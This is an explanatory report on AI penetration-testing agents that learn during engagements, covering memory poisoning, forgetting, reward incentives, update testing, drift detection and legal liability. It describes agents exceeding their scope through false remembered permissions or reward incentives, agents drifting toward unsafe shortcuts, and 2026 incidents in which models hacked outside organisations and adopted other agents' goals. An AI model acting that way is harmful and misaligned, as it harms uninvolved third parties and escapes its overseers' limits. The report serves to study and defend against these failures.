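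In one example, a buyer was allowed to order lunches and coffee, and the approver later limited this to lunches. An accounting record then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model treated that label as permission, and the second model ordered the refreshments.

The mistake was rare when a model wrote the memory from the full history at once. The second model carried out far more unauthorised requests when the first model updated the memory piece by piece, as an agent does on the job.

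| How the model wrote the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out, average | Security tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, all at once | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Free text, piece by piece | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| Structured records, all at once | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Structured records, piece by piece | 27.7% | 10.5% |

The chance that false permission in memory leads to an unauthorised action is

P(memory wrongly allows it) × P(agent acts, given that memory allows it)

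The agent was already following its recorded permissions (the second factor was 99.0% in the matched trials), so making it follow them more closely wouldn't help.

Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates cut the average for structured records from 27.7% to 4.3%. But the benefit can be brief. In one procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild. Telling the writing model to record only permissions from an authorised approver halved the average, but on security tasks the instruction raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%. It also reduced the share of legitimate requests that the agent carried out.

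If the booking company's support software lists the agent's test accounts under "reservation management", the agent could similarly treat its permission to cancel its own test reservations as permission to manage all reservations. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the scope in a separate file that the agent can read but not edit. Ordinary software should check the agent's actions against that file wherever possible.

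### Learning one task and forgetting another

An agent that learns by updating its weights can also lose one skill by learning another. Training changes the weights to produce the new behaviour, which can alter an old behaviour that depends on the same weights (Nolle, Cusack and colleagues, 2025, *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*). Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

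In this invented example, one weight, w, determines the agent's error on two pages. The error is (w − 1)² on the search page and (w − 3)² on the reviews page. After training on the search page, w is 1, so the errors are 0 and 4. One update on the reviews page then moves w to 2, which lowers the error on the reviews page from 4 to 1 but raises the error on the search page from 0 to 1. If training continues until w is 3, the error on the reviews page falls to 0, but the error on the search page rises to 4, and feedback from the reviews page does not show that increase.

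Elastic weight consolidation tries to limit the damage by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With one earlier task, the training procedure minimises

new loss + sum over weights of (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the earlier task.
- Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to the earlier task.
- λ sets how strongly the procedure protects old skills.

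In the example, setting (λ/2)F to 1 makes training stop at w = 2, with an error of 1 on each page. Raising it to 3 protects the old skill more, but the agent learns less of the new one. Training then stops at w = 1.5, with an error of 0.25 on the search page and 2.25 on the reviews page.

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues tested this on simulated cars in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent learned to park in four kinds of space, one after another, with 500,000 steps of practice for each. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average difference between the agent's performance on each earlier task at the end of training and just after learning that task. On a scale where complete success is 1, backward transfer was −0.904 without elastic weight consolidation, so the agent lost nearly everything it had learned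 about the first three tasks. With the best settings they tried for elastic weight consolidation, it was −0.764, so the method reduced forgetting but left most of it.

When the researchers mixed the four tasks during training, the agents did about as well on each task as agents trained only on that task. The network was therefore large enough for all four, and the forgetting came from learning them in sequence.

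Another algorithm used a method called replay, storing its last million steps of experience and training on them again. It continued to park well in the first kind of space until about step 1.25 million, when new experience was replacing the old in storage. Replay delays forgetting for as long as the old examples remain. The testing firm could keep examples from every part of the booking site for ten days, but a vendor using replay for years would have to retain many clients' data.

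An agent that stores lessons as text doesn't overwrite its weights, but it can still fail to use what it learned earlier. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments consulted only three lessons at each step. If ten new lessons about the search page match the current situation better than an old warning about request rates, the warning stays in memory but doesn't reach the model. The firm should put such warnings in instructions that the agent always receives.

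### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

A penetration-testing agent can learn bad habits if the firm rewards it for the number of findings it reports. Suppose it earns 1 point for each finding that the validator confirms and loses nothing for a rejected one. Reporting every suspicion then pays, however weak the evidence. If a rejected finding costs c points and p is the chance that the validator confirms it, reporting pays when

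p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 0.25, the agent should report anything with more than a 20% chance of being real. At that threshold, the expert would need about five judgements to confirm one finding, and she has only five judgements a day for findings and lessons combined. With a penalty of 4, the threshold rises to 80%. The agent would then not report a flaw it considers 70% likely to be real, even if the flaw could expose every customer's details.

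Weighting the points by severity would help with serious flaws, but it would also give the agent a reason to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. The validator should therefore set the severity used in the reward.

Similar incentives can lead the agent to test systems outside its scope. Suppose each confirmed finding earns 1 point, and in an hour the agent can expect 0.1 findings on the well-tested public site or 0.5 on a neglected system just outside the scope. It loses 3 points if the expert notices that it has left the scope, which happens 10% of the time. Leaving the scope then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 points, twice as much as staying within it. The penalty would have to exceed 4 points to make staying the better choice, and more if the expert noticed less often. Giving no credit for findings outside the scope removes the incentive.

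An agent that never calculates a reward can still have this problem if it stores its successes with the praise they received, as the customer service agent did with refunds. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe answers that took more effort. After each of three rounds, the agent stored its response and the feedback. On tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 73.5% in the first round to 94.0% in the third. Without the feedback, it rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The rates started high because the researchers had put misleading memories into the agent's store.

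For the booking company, the equivalent would be an expert who praises quick results and complains when the agent asks for permission. A tired validator could have a similar effect by confirming a false finding, because the agent may then store the weak evidence for it as a successful example.

A reward can also suit one task and fail on another. In Nolle and colleagues' parking experiments, the reward depended on the car's direction. This worked for most spaces, but in parallel parking it penalised a car for facing the opposite way, even though either direction was acceptable. The agent succeeded only about 60% of the time, even with more training. When the researchers corrected the reward, the agent at first learned to stop beside the space. It parked successfully only after they also adjusted the training settings. A testing firm that rewards an agent for each new page it explores could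 have similar trouble when the agent needs to stop exploring and confirm a finding.

### What the tested system can put into memory

A testing agent reads a lot of text that its operator didn't write, including pages, error messages and customer reviews. Some of this text may be false, by accident or because someone wants to mislead the agent. If the agent summarises a false statement as a lesson, the statement can outlast the page it came from, and the agent may treat it as its own experience on a later test.

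*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences target malicious instructions that reach an agent while it works. Poisoning, which includes the corruption of stored memory, has received less attention. The misleading memories in Xie and colleagues' benchmark were mostly accurate but left out a warning or generalised too far, so a filter for false statements could miss them.

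The testing firm can use three defences together:

- **Record where each lesson came from.** The record should name the client, the page or person, the date and whoever approved the lesson. Text from the booking site can then support a lesson about how the site behaves, but never a lesson about what the owner permits.
- **Quarantine new lessons.** The agent keeps each one in a separate store and can't use it until there is independent support. It can confirm a lesson about the search filter by repeating a harmless check, which saves the expert's time for lessons that would change how the agent treats customers' data.
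- **Keep clients' data apart.** Each client gets its own memory, and the firm closes it at the end of the engagement. This limits how far a false lesson can spread, and prevents one client's weaknesses from appearing in another's report.

None of these measures is enough alone. Cerruti and colleagues point out that a check of origins can't detect when a permission from the right person has the wrong limits or has expired. Separating clients also makes an agent like AWE slower, because it saves time by reusing what worked on earlier targets. The firm could let the agent carry general techniques to the next engagement after a person has removed the client's details and approved the techniques.

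Scripts need the same treatment as written lessons, since they may contain a client's addresses or passwords. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent's collection of tools keeps growing and the agent keeps a dangerous tool because it is useful. The paper calls this irreversible, which seems too strong, since people can edit the collection. But someone has to look for the dangerous tools, and each useful result makes the agent more likely to keep them.

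Xie and colleagues also gave agents a tool for correcting their memories. On question-and-answer tasks, one large Qwen model gave unsafe answers 76.9% of the time in the third round. A safety instruction reduced this to 45.4%, and adding the correction tool reduced it to 16.7%. The tool helped much less when the misleading memories described procedures. The same model's unsafe rate fell from 83.1% to 70.0%, and Llama 3.3's stayed at about 90%. Much of what a testing agent remembers is procedural, so these smaller improvements are probably a better guide to how much the tool would help one.

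### Would it be safer not to learn?

Freezing the agent would prevent all agent drift, but environment drift would continue. For example, the F1 score of the Android malware detector in Chen and colleagues' study fell by 0.23 in six months without updates. A frozen testing agent would have no information about a kind of weakness that researchers discovered after its training, unless someone provided it.

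In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents in simulated worlds and then changed the rules. In one world, agents learned to open a door with a yellow key, and then only a blue key worked. Their performance often dropped abruptly at the change and recovered as they learned the new rule, though not always to its earlier level. In another world, dangerous lava became safe to cross, but some agents never discovered this shortcut, even though they were still learning. A testing agent could miss a new weakness in the same way if it had learned to avoid the technique that would reveal it.

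These were games and simulated robots, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about penetration tests. The malware detector gives a rough idea of the timescale in security. If it had declined at a steady rate, its F1 score would have fallen by only about 0.013 in ten days. The booking site could change much more than that in a single release, but an agent with a frozen policy can still examine the new pages, and it can repeat its checks of the search filter on day four without a permanent update.

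Freezing the agent therefore makes much more sense during a ten-day test than over a year. During the test, the firm could keep the weights and workflow fixed and allow only lessons that the expert has approved. Any lesson specific to the site would have an expiry date. After the test, the firm could retrain the agent on old and new examples together and try it on a copy before the next engagement. If the booking company releases major new code on day four, the firm should discard the affected lessons at once and let the agent examine those pages again.

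## How can harmful changes be caught and undone?

Software companies release updates in stages and keep old versions in case something goes wrong. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same practice to AI agents. The agent has a single line of versions, and each new one must pass tests before it replaces the last. The tests focus on tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. A testing firm can do most of this on a copy of the booking site, but it can run only a limited number of tests, and restoring an old version of the agent doesn't repair the live site.

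### The life of one update

Suppose that on day one the agent writes a script that changes the reservation number in a web address to see whether the site shows someone else's reservation. To clean up, the script then cancels the reservations it opened. The firm's software saves the script as a proposed update that the agent can't use yet, together with the log that prompted it and the version of the agent that wrote it.

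*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for what should happen next. The firm freezes the update so nobody can change it during the tests, and writes down what must improve and what must not get worse. Here the agent should find more access flaws without altering a stranger's reservation. The test cases must be new to the agent, because it may have written the update with the old ones in mind. Lonkar has tried these rules only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

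That night, the firm runs the agent with and without the script on a copy of the site filled with invented customers. The script finds more flaws, but in some runs its clean-up step cancels an invented customer's reservation. The firm rejects the script, and the agent writes a version that cancels only reservations in its own test accounts. This version counts as a new update and needs fresh test cases, because the agent learned what to fix from the first set.

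The corrected script passes, so on day two the firm runs a small trial on a few low-risk tasks, known as a canary release. Lonkar suggests limiting such a trial's length and budget, the tools the agent can reach and how often it can use them. An agent that can change records may need to start in shadow mode, where the software logs the new version's proposed actions without carrying them out. The expert compares these proposals with what the current version does. The firm then lets the script run on two test accounts, with a limit of 20 requests. The agent must not learn anything else during the trial, because the firm would then be watching a different agent from the one it tested.

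Nothing goes wrong, and on day three the firm keeps the script. On day four the booking company releases new code that changes how a page identifies the owner of a reservation. The script misidentifies a stranger's reservation as a test one and cancels it. The firm stops the agent and restores the version without the script.

A rollback like this happens only after an update has done harm. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), which studies robot skills, compares a check before release with a rule that releases every update and restores the previous version if performance falls more than 15% below its recent median. The firm needs the check to catch harmful updates before they are in use, and it also needs rollback because no test on day one could have included the code from day four.

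Some systems use a check that takes less compute. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a language model reads the old and new instructions and scores whether the new ones keep the useful rules and add something general. This could catch an update that deletes a warning. But the check doesn't run the update, so a harmful clean-up step that looks sensible on the page could easily get through.

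### Comparing two versions

Suppose the current agent passes 80 of 100 test tasks and a new version passes 83. The new version may have solved 15 tasks that the current one failed and failed 12 that the current one solved. If one of those 12 tests whether the agent leaves strangers' reservations alone, the new version has a serious problem despite its higher score.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that edit their own written instructions, using four language models and five benchmarks, none of them about security. When an agent kept every edit that raised its average score, the accepted edits made it fail up to 45.6% of the tasks it could already do.

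Their alternative runs both versions on the same tasks and counts wins (w), which only the new version solves, and losses (ℓ), which only the old version solves. If the two versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, so the chance of at least w wins is

P(at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses)

The agent keeps the edit only if this chance is small, usually below 5%. Five wins and three losses give 36%, which is weak evidence of improvement. Eight wins and no losses give 0.4%. The 15 wins and 12 losses in the example give about 35%, so the firm would keep the old version.

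The rule can also count a loss more heavily than a win. If a loss counts λ times as much, the coin lands heads with probability λ/(1 + λ) instead of one half. With λ = 3, the coin has a 10% chance of landing heads eight times in a row (0.75⁸), so an edit with eight wins and no losses still fails. In the experiments, the full method cut the share of broken tasks to between 0% and 5.1% and raised the final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. But the statistical guarantee covers only one comparison at a time, and Wang and colleagues reused the same validation tasks for many edits.

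Small losses can also add up. If the firm lets each update lower the agent's success rate to two points below the previous version's, ten updates could lower it by 20 points without failing a test. Lonkar therefore compares the abilities that need protection with those of a fixed reference version. If the firm replaces the reference, it tests the new one against the old, which keeps the total permitted loss visible. If three replacements may each lose one point and the agent may fall two points below the latest reference, it can end up at most five points below where it started, provided the tests measure its abilities correctly.

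### What a saved version must contain

A saved version needs everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including its weights, memory, tools, prompts, workflow and permissions. Lonkar adds the versions of outside services and the steps for converting memory back to an older format. If the model runs on another company's servers, the testing firm probably can't save the weights, so it should record the exact model version and check that the provider still offers it.

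The agent's prompts, tools and configuration files also have to be compatible with each other. *SEAGym* (2026), an environment for evaluating agents that improve themselves, describes an update that added a setting to a configuration file before the component that reads the file could accept it. All ten tasks in the next batch failed before they started. Restoring an old prompt alongside a new tool could cause a similar failure, so the firm should practise a full restore before the live test.

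Restoring old memory also removes good lessons. If the agent learned on day two to send no more than two requests a second to the search page, restoring the memory from day one removes that limit. The firm can avoid this by storing approved lessons separately and adding them back after the restore. Restoring an old copy can also bring back outdated permissions. If the owner narrows the scope on day three, a copy from day two still contains the wider scope. The saved copy should record what the agent was allowed to do at the time, but a restored agent should always follow the current scope.

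None of this undoes what the agent did to the site. The stranger's reservation stays cancelled, and the company may already have sold the room to someone else. To repair this, the firm needs a log of every change the agent makes on the site, with the previous value and a way to restore it. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Lonkar recommends identifying these actions before the new version can take them and controlling them more strictly.

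### A drift alarm

Between releases, an automatic alarm can detect gradual change. The Page-Hinkley test, which originated in a 1954 paper by the statistician Page, adds up small movements in one direction and signals a change when the total passes a set threshold.

On the booking site, the agent asks the expert about roughly 10 of every 100 doubtful decisions. If it starts to underestimate possible losses, it will ask less often. A version of the test that watches for a fall is

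gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ) − δ)

- xₜ is the number of questions in the latest block of 100 doubtful decisions.
- μ is the normal number, here 10.
- δ is a small allowance for harmless variation, here 1.
- The alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold λ, here 8.

There are two blocks a day. In this invented run, the agent's behaviour changes at the start of day three, in block 5.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
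|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (x) | 11 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Running total (g) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

In block 6, for example, g rises from 2 to 2 + (10 − 6) − 1 = 5. The alarm sounds after block 8, at the end of day four. By then the agent has made 400 doubtful decisions since the change and asked about 25 of them instead of about 40.

Raising the threshold λ to 12 would have delayed the alarm past the end of day four, but a lower threshold causes more false alarms. Even with λ at 8, if each decision independently has a 10% chance of prompting a question, chance alone would set off the alarm about once in 55 blocks, or in roughly a quarter of ten-day tests. Real decisions aren't independent, because the agent may spend a whole morning on one risky page. In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), the test raised about ten times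 too many alarms on related measurements until the researchers averaged those measurements in blocks of 100. They chose δ and λ using recordings from stable periods, and the testing firm could do the same with logs from earlier engagements.

A change detector's default settings may make it useless in a short test. By default, the Page-Hinkley detector in the software library CapyMOA needs at least 30 observations before it can report a change, but the booking site produces only 20 blocks in ten days.

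*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) describes ADWIN, a method that sets the comparison period automatically, so the firm doesn't have to choose one. ADWIN keeps a window of recent data and, after each new observation, checks whether the window can be split into two parts with clearly different averages. If chance is unlikely to explain the difference, it reports a change and discards the older part. While it finds no change, the window grows, which helps it detect slow drift. In the run above, the first four blocks average 10 questions and the last four average 6.25, but with only eight blocks, ADWIN might need more data under a strict setting before it reports a change.

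Discarding old data makes sense after environment drift, because the data describes a site that no longer exists. It is dangerous after agent drift, because the agent's worse behaviour becomes the standard for later comparisons. Versions of the Page-Hinkley test that use a running average have the same weakness. To detect agent drift, the firm should keep a fixed baseline from before the agent started learning.

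### What an alarm can miss

Many drift detectors track the agent's error rate, so they need correct verdicts, which *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes are costly. Verdicts can also arrive days late, which equally delays any alarm based on false findings. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) points out that the Page-Hinkley test can also run on data that need no verdict. The firm could count questions to the expert, requests per minute or attempts to change a reservation. These signals are available sooner, but their meaning is less certain. For example, the agent may ask fewer questions because it has moved to safer pages.

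A measure can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In the robot experiments, success on one difficult task was so rare that the rate could be zero both before and after a harmful update, even though a more detailed score showed the damage. Similarly, a testing agent might keep reporting four findings a day but start using customers' accounts to reach them. The firm should therefore track how the agent works as well as what it finds.

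If harmful updates are rare, most of the updates that a test rejects may be good ones. Ndichu and colleagues describe this problem of false alarms for security alerts. Suppose 2 of 100 updates are harmful, and a test catches 80% of harmful updates but also rejects 5% of good ones. On average, it will reject 1.6 harmful updates and 4.9 good ones, so about three-quarters of the rejections are mistakes. That is acceptable if a rejection only delays an improvement, but a firm that sees many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether.

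### How much testing can show

Suppose the new version completes 300 independent runs on the copy without leaving the scope. If its true rate of violations per run is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

After about 300 clean runs, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the agent leaves the scope in less than about 1% of runs. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. A rate of 1% may still be too high. At that rate, an agent that carries out 100 similar tasks during the ten-day test would have a 63% chance of leaving the scope at least once. The firm would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 0.1%.

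A small test can miss frequent failures. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an airline-booking rule that its system accepted after the rule passed all 16 checks. By the same calculation, the rule's true failure rate could be as high as 17%.

Comparing success rates also takes many runs. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this fall with the usual 5% significance test, the number of runs for each version is approximately

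n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

or about 200. With 20 runs per version, the same formula gives only about a 14% chance of detecting the fall. Running both versions on the same tasks can help. If the new version breaks 12% of tasks and fixes 2%, about 110 shared tasks are enough.

Researchers rarely have that many runs. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran each of their penetration-testing setups three times on three applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Results varied considerably between runs, and no setup found every vulnerability in a single run. They warn that with so few runs, a statistically insignificant difference doesn't mean the agents are equally good. Their method doesn't measure whether an agent avoids destructive actions.

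These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble the live test. If the firm repeats ten tasks 30 times each, it learns a lot about those tasks but little about the rest of the site. The evaluator may also be too generous. In Lonkar's simulation, a rule that relied on a very generous evaluator accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. Lonkar's stricter rule accepted none, but it needs far more data. Even with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 checks of the evaluator for each measure, it failed to accept 24% to 47% of the good updates.

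### After every task or in batches?

Suppose each new version needs 300 runs on the copy, and the firm also uses 200 of them to compare its success rate with the previous version's. If a run takes ten minutes and the agent costs $18.21 an hour, as the cheaper version of ARTEMIS did, testing one version costs about $910. The first comparison also needs about 200 runs of the original agent, which are not included in the table.

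| When the agent changes | Versions to test | Runs | Hours of running | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each of 100 tasks | 100 | 30,000 | 5,000 | $91,000 |
| Every night | 10 | 3,000 | 500 | $9,100 |
| Once, after the engagement | 1 | 300 | 50 | $910 |

An agent that updates after every task would therefore have to use most of its updates with little or no testing. Frequent updates also mean that more useless ones will pass by chance. If 100 updates make no real difference and each has a 5% chance of passing the test for improvement, about five will pass. To prevent this, Lonkar divides a fixed total risk of error among all the tests and gives each later test a smaller share, which makes each successive update harder to approve.

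Batches also give the agent more evidence to learn from. *SEAGym*, however, describes a batch of ten failed tasks, nine of which failed because of software errors. The agent based its update on the only real failure, a chess puzzle, and the resulting change was reasonable but narrow.

Testing lessons in batches makes useful ones wait longer, and if a batch of ten fails, the firm has to find out which lesson caused the problem, perhaps by testing half of them at a time. A nightly batch is just about practical, since eight copies of the site could complete 300 runs in a little over six hours. But the cost is another reason to freeze the agent during a ten-day test, except for lessons that the expert approves, and to test one batch of changes afterwards. An update like the reservation script should wait unless the firm can run a full night of tests.

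### HackerOne's programme

HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, has described how it uses live tests to improve a commercial testing agent. It launched the service in January 2026. Willis writes in *Why Real-World Testing Makes Agentic Pentesting Smarter Over Time* that the company first ran its agents against more than 100 real web applications, in industries including finance, insurance and education. All the figures here are HackerOne's own.

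The company uses benchmarks to catch regressions before it releases a new version. Live tests reveal problems missing from the benchmarks, such as unusual login systems, and human researchers validate the outcomes. Willis reports that this work added coverage of three kinds of vulnerability and cut the agent's crash rate on unfamiliar applications by about 20%. Some improvements reached the product within hours of the first observation. Agarwal adds in *The Agents Behind Hackerone Agentic PTaaS* that the company runs its agents alongside its ordinary penetration tests, with the customer's permission, to check the quality of the agents' findings.

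Engineers, not the agent, seem to make the lasting changes. Willis attributes the speed to engineers and researchers who work closely with the feedback. HackerOne's *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest* likewise says that feedback from each test goes to staff and product development, and it rules out using customers' data to train or improve the company's models or agents. The agent adapts during a test, but this alone isn't persistent learning.

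One possible exception is that past findings and results inform later tests of the same customer's systems. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the agent reads them itself or staff use them to plan the work. Another company page, *Pentesting Must Evolve*, advertises agents "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence". This may refer to general methods that researchers developed, which would be consistent with the promise about customers' data, but the wording is ambiguous.

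HackerOne also reports that, on its own benchmarks, about 88% of the agent's findings were accurate. That figure doesn't show how often the agent left its scope or disrupted a site. These accounts also don't give the number of runs an update must pass or how many updates the company has rejected or rolled back. The company could test carefully and still make improvements within hours if it does many runs at once. For example, 300 ten-minute runs, done 25 at a time, would take two hours.

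## Who answers for an agent that has changed since it was approved?

The booking company signed its authorisation before the test began and before the agent's reservation script existed. The testing firm adopted the script on day three, and on day four the script cancelled a stranger's reservation.

The cancellation was outside the scope whichever version of the agent did it. Whether the update itself matters depends on how the authorisation is worded. If the company named only the firm, the systems and the dates, an updated agent that keeps to the scope is still doing authorised work, however much it has changed. If the company named one version of the agent, even a harmless scan by the updated agent may be unauthorised, and the firm would need a new signature each time the agent learned something.

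### What the parties owe each other

Hanstock, a barrister who advises on security testing, writes that contracts have handled most of the risks for three decades, but that an agent needs explicit rules where a human tester would use judgement. The contract has to set a rate limit for the agent and conditions that stop the test automatically, where a person would slow down by instinct on seeing the site struggle. A person also knows afterwards what they created on the site, but someone has to reconstruct an agent's work from the agent's own logs.

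A contract for the booking test could divide the duties like this:

| Party | Before the test | When something changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Set the scope, and get consent from any other company whose systems the test would touch | Tell the firm about new code and changes of scope |
| Testing firm | Describe the agent, its limits and how it learns | Test and approve updates, report the important ones, stop the test if the agent leaves the scope |
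| Operator | Know the scope and how to stop the agent | Judge the cases she receives and report problems |
| Model developer | State the model's known limits and conditions of use | Give notice before changing or withdrawing the model |

The developer usually has a contract with the testing firm but not with the owner. If a fault in the model cancels reservations, the owner would normally claim against the firm, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. The contract between the owner and the firm can settle which of them pays, but as Hanstock points out, it can't bind outsiders whose systems the agent has touched.

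Existing testing schemes already assign responsibilities. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* requires a testing company to have a person accountable for each of three things: the business side of the service, its technical health and the oversight of individual tests. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide to testing financial firms, includes a matrix of responsibilities. A contract for a learning agent would need to add a row to such a matrix for the person who approves the agent's updates.

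Professional bodies have started to write rules for AI-led testing. Simpson (2026) announced in July that CREST, which accredits security companies, was adding two sets of requirements to its standards, one on responsible use of AI across a company and one on AI in penetration tests. In CREST's research, 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI, and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it. Only 9% used autonomous, agent-based testing, so most of their AI use is for tasks such as scanning and writing reports.

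According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, ten companies have received the optional penetration testing accreditation. Simpson's announcement covers governance, oversight and transparency, but doesn't mention agents that change during a test. OWASP's rule on notifying customers of updates is more relevant, but the firm and the owner would still have to agree on whether something the agent learns counts as an update.

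### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four AI developers got into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in environments that should have been sealed off. The evaluations were measuring the models' capabilities. They weren't penetration tests of the organisations, none of which had agreed to be tested.

| Developer | Outside organisations affected | How the developer found out | When it told the public |
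|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services | Its own security alert | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Its own review of old records | 30 July |
| Meta | One online service | The evaluation company told it | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | The evaluation company told it | September, after a newspaper report |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an alert on 19 July started an investigation, which connected OpenAI's models to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI then told Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its part on 21 July. In a later update to that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added the four accounts and promised to notify the services' owners directly.

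The other three developers' incidents happened in evaluations run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's earliest incident to April. Anthropic found its incidents on 23 and 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. At first it could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Irregular told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google's incidents had happened in May, and Google said it made sure all three companies knew. OpenAI also disclosed a separate breach of an unnamed institution's website. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* traces that breach to the same Irregular evaluation.

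The companies described their responsibility differently, even where the same fault in Irregular's setup was involved. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a promise about repairs and did not admit legal liability. Meta's spokesperson attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues on its end.

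OpenAI wrote that its incident "should never have occurred" and criticised its own response to early warnings. One of its teams had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

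None of these accounts gives learning during the evaluation as the cause. Anthropic attributes its incidents mainly to the internet access and to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. OpenAI comes closest, reporting that training before the evaluation had reinforced some kinds of cheating, which "may have contributed", and that agents used notes left by other agents and adopted their goals. Those notes resemble a shared memory that nobody had approved. But OpenAI also lists other causes, including impossible tasks and missing safeguards, and doesn't separate their effects. The incidents are therefore evidence about reporting and responsibility, but only weak evidence about drift.

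### When an agent leaves the scope, has someone broken the law?

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and some of its offences also cover exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. On this reading, opening a stranger's reservation from a test account is legally more serious than scanning the search page at an hour the contract forbids, which may be only a breach of contract.

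The court did not decide whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or whether a technical barrier is required. This matters in a penetration test because the agent's job is to get past technical barriers, and a written document sets the scope.

Intent is harder to establish. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, discuss a provision covering anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and so "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and runs it with some connection to outside networks. But recklessness in this provision concerns the damage, while the access must still be intentional. A testing firm that told its agent to stay within the scope can say that it intended no unauthorized access.

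Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across a network and did damage without further direction from him. In 2021, another court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car. Both defendants had deliberately sent their software to the computers it affected, so neither case settles who is responsible when an agent picks a target its operator had forbidden.

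Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports law firms' view that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. In a related ruling on 5 August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had broken the CFAA by entering customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that acts against instructions.

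Prosecuting the company has the same difficulty. According to an article on Mondaq, a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and an AI system has no intent of its own. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so intent is an obstacle there too. An ordinary negligence claim would not require intent, since the victim has to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss.

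In the United Kingdom, the basic offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to secure access and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that this offence may not cover companies that release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Section 3 covers recklessness about damage to a computer's operation, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

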